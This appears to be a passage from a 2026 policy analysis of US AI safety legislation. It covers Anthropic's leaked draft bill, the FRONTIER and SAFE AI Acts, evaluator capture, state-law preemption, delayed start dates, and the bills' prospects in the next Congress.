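Anthropic had meanwhile written its own bill and was showing it to members of Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. A company spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and said Anthropic had been advocating them since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

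Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds, but the draft lists fewer causes: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model's escape from its developer's control. Help with a chemical or nuclear weapon would apparently not count. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they evaluated could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

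Safety groups were angry, and Anthropic's reputation as the careful company made them angrier. Hashim (2026) sets out their main complaints in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, so Bullock expected them to compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available". The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what made a model safe. To stop a release, it would have to persuade a federal judge, who would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

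The draft would also have overridden the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That might have ruled out a case like Public Citizen's November lawsuit, which relies on California law.

Anthropic had a legitimate reason to want a judge involved. The Pentagon had blacklisted it in March, and in June the Commerce Department had forced it, without a hearing, to withdraw its best models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought the company now feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against anyone. But requiring officials to get a court order before they act is a poor safeguard when harm could occur within hours, particularly if the developer publishes the model for anyone to copy. Congress could protect companies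 nearly as well by letting officials act first and requiring a judge to review the order within days.

Hashim also thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. But he thinks it came at the wrong time, because stronger rules had become politically possible. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough". By 20 October the company had promised to revise it, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

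### Would licensing protect the leading companies?

The new bills face the same charge of regulatory capture that critics made against licensing in 2023. The concern about small companies is weak in the case of the July FRONTIER Act, because a start-up that has not spent $1 billion on AI in three years would escape the main duties, and one that has can afford an auditor. Anthropic's draft also fits the theory poorly. If strict licensing favored leading companies, one might expect a leading company to ask for it, but Anthropic asked for unlicensed evaluators and a regulator that needs a judge's permission. It did want relief from state laws, which would have been worth a good deal to it.

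The objection is stronger against the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth. If CAISI let every company's models improve by the same percentage each year, the leading company would stay ahead, and a challenger with a better method could not use it to catch up. Limits on computing or other inputs could be fairer if CAISI set one ceiling for everyone, since it would restrict the biggest spenders first. The draft allows either approach. Whether the limits protect incumbents would therefore depend on how CAISI set them, and companies would lobby hard over those decisions.

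Government testers would also prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, which is one route to capture. But evaluators who spent years inside a company might come to see things its way, or hope to work there. Bank regulators face the same problem and deal with it partly by moving examiners between banks.

### Is 18 months too long?

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act's delayed start its biggest problem. If Congress passed it in July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, the month Donald Trump leaves office. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that AI may be able to improve itself without human help in 2027. If he is right, the Act's limits on automated research would take effect after AI had gained the ability they were written to control.

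The sponsors' best reply is that the Commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately. An agency also needs time to hire people who can test frontier models, and CAISI has few of them. Hastily written rules are easier for companies to overturn in court.

This explains only some of the delay. The July FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write their first rules and companies a year to publish their frameworks. Congress could start the simple duties early, such as reporting accidents and giving existing government testers access, and leave the embedded evaluators for later. Emergency powers are also less useful without testing, because the secretary would have to learn of a danger from the company, a whistleblower or the news.

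### Prospects in the next Congress

Neither chamber of Congress has voted on any of the four bills. The July FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action after that. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released the text of the SAFE AI Act only as a discussion draft, on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. All four will lapse in early January, as will the superintelligence ban.

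The prospects for legislation looked poor in the autumn. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders in September for a vote, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." But Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing before a recess lasting until after the election, and Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Mark Warner explained the inaction by saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). He said this after the summer's accidents, which evidently had not met that threshold.

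Democrats will control both chambers in January, which removes Johnson's power to keep a bill off the House floor. Ted Lieu has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Schiff says he has been hearing about the existential threat for years. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he compares the moment to Congress's failure to regulate social media. A bill will probably still need several Republican votes to pass the Senate, and Trump could veto it.

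Preemption is the main obstacle to winning Republican support. The July FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors and would have replaced some state laws. After Trahan dropped that provision, none of them formally joined her new version, though she says she is still talking to Obernolte. Companies have also lost their main reason to help, because the new version sets only a federal minimum that states can exceed. Maloy suggests another way to win Republicans, by appealing to those who value the states' power to make their own rules. Hawley already opposes preemption, and his bill would give the Energy Department the testing role without changing state law. It would require less of companies than the SAFE AI Act and already has a Senate sponsor from each party. Compulsory federal testing without a general licensing system may therefore have the best chance of the ideas now before Congress.
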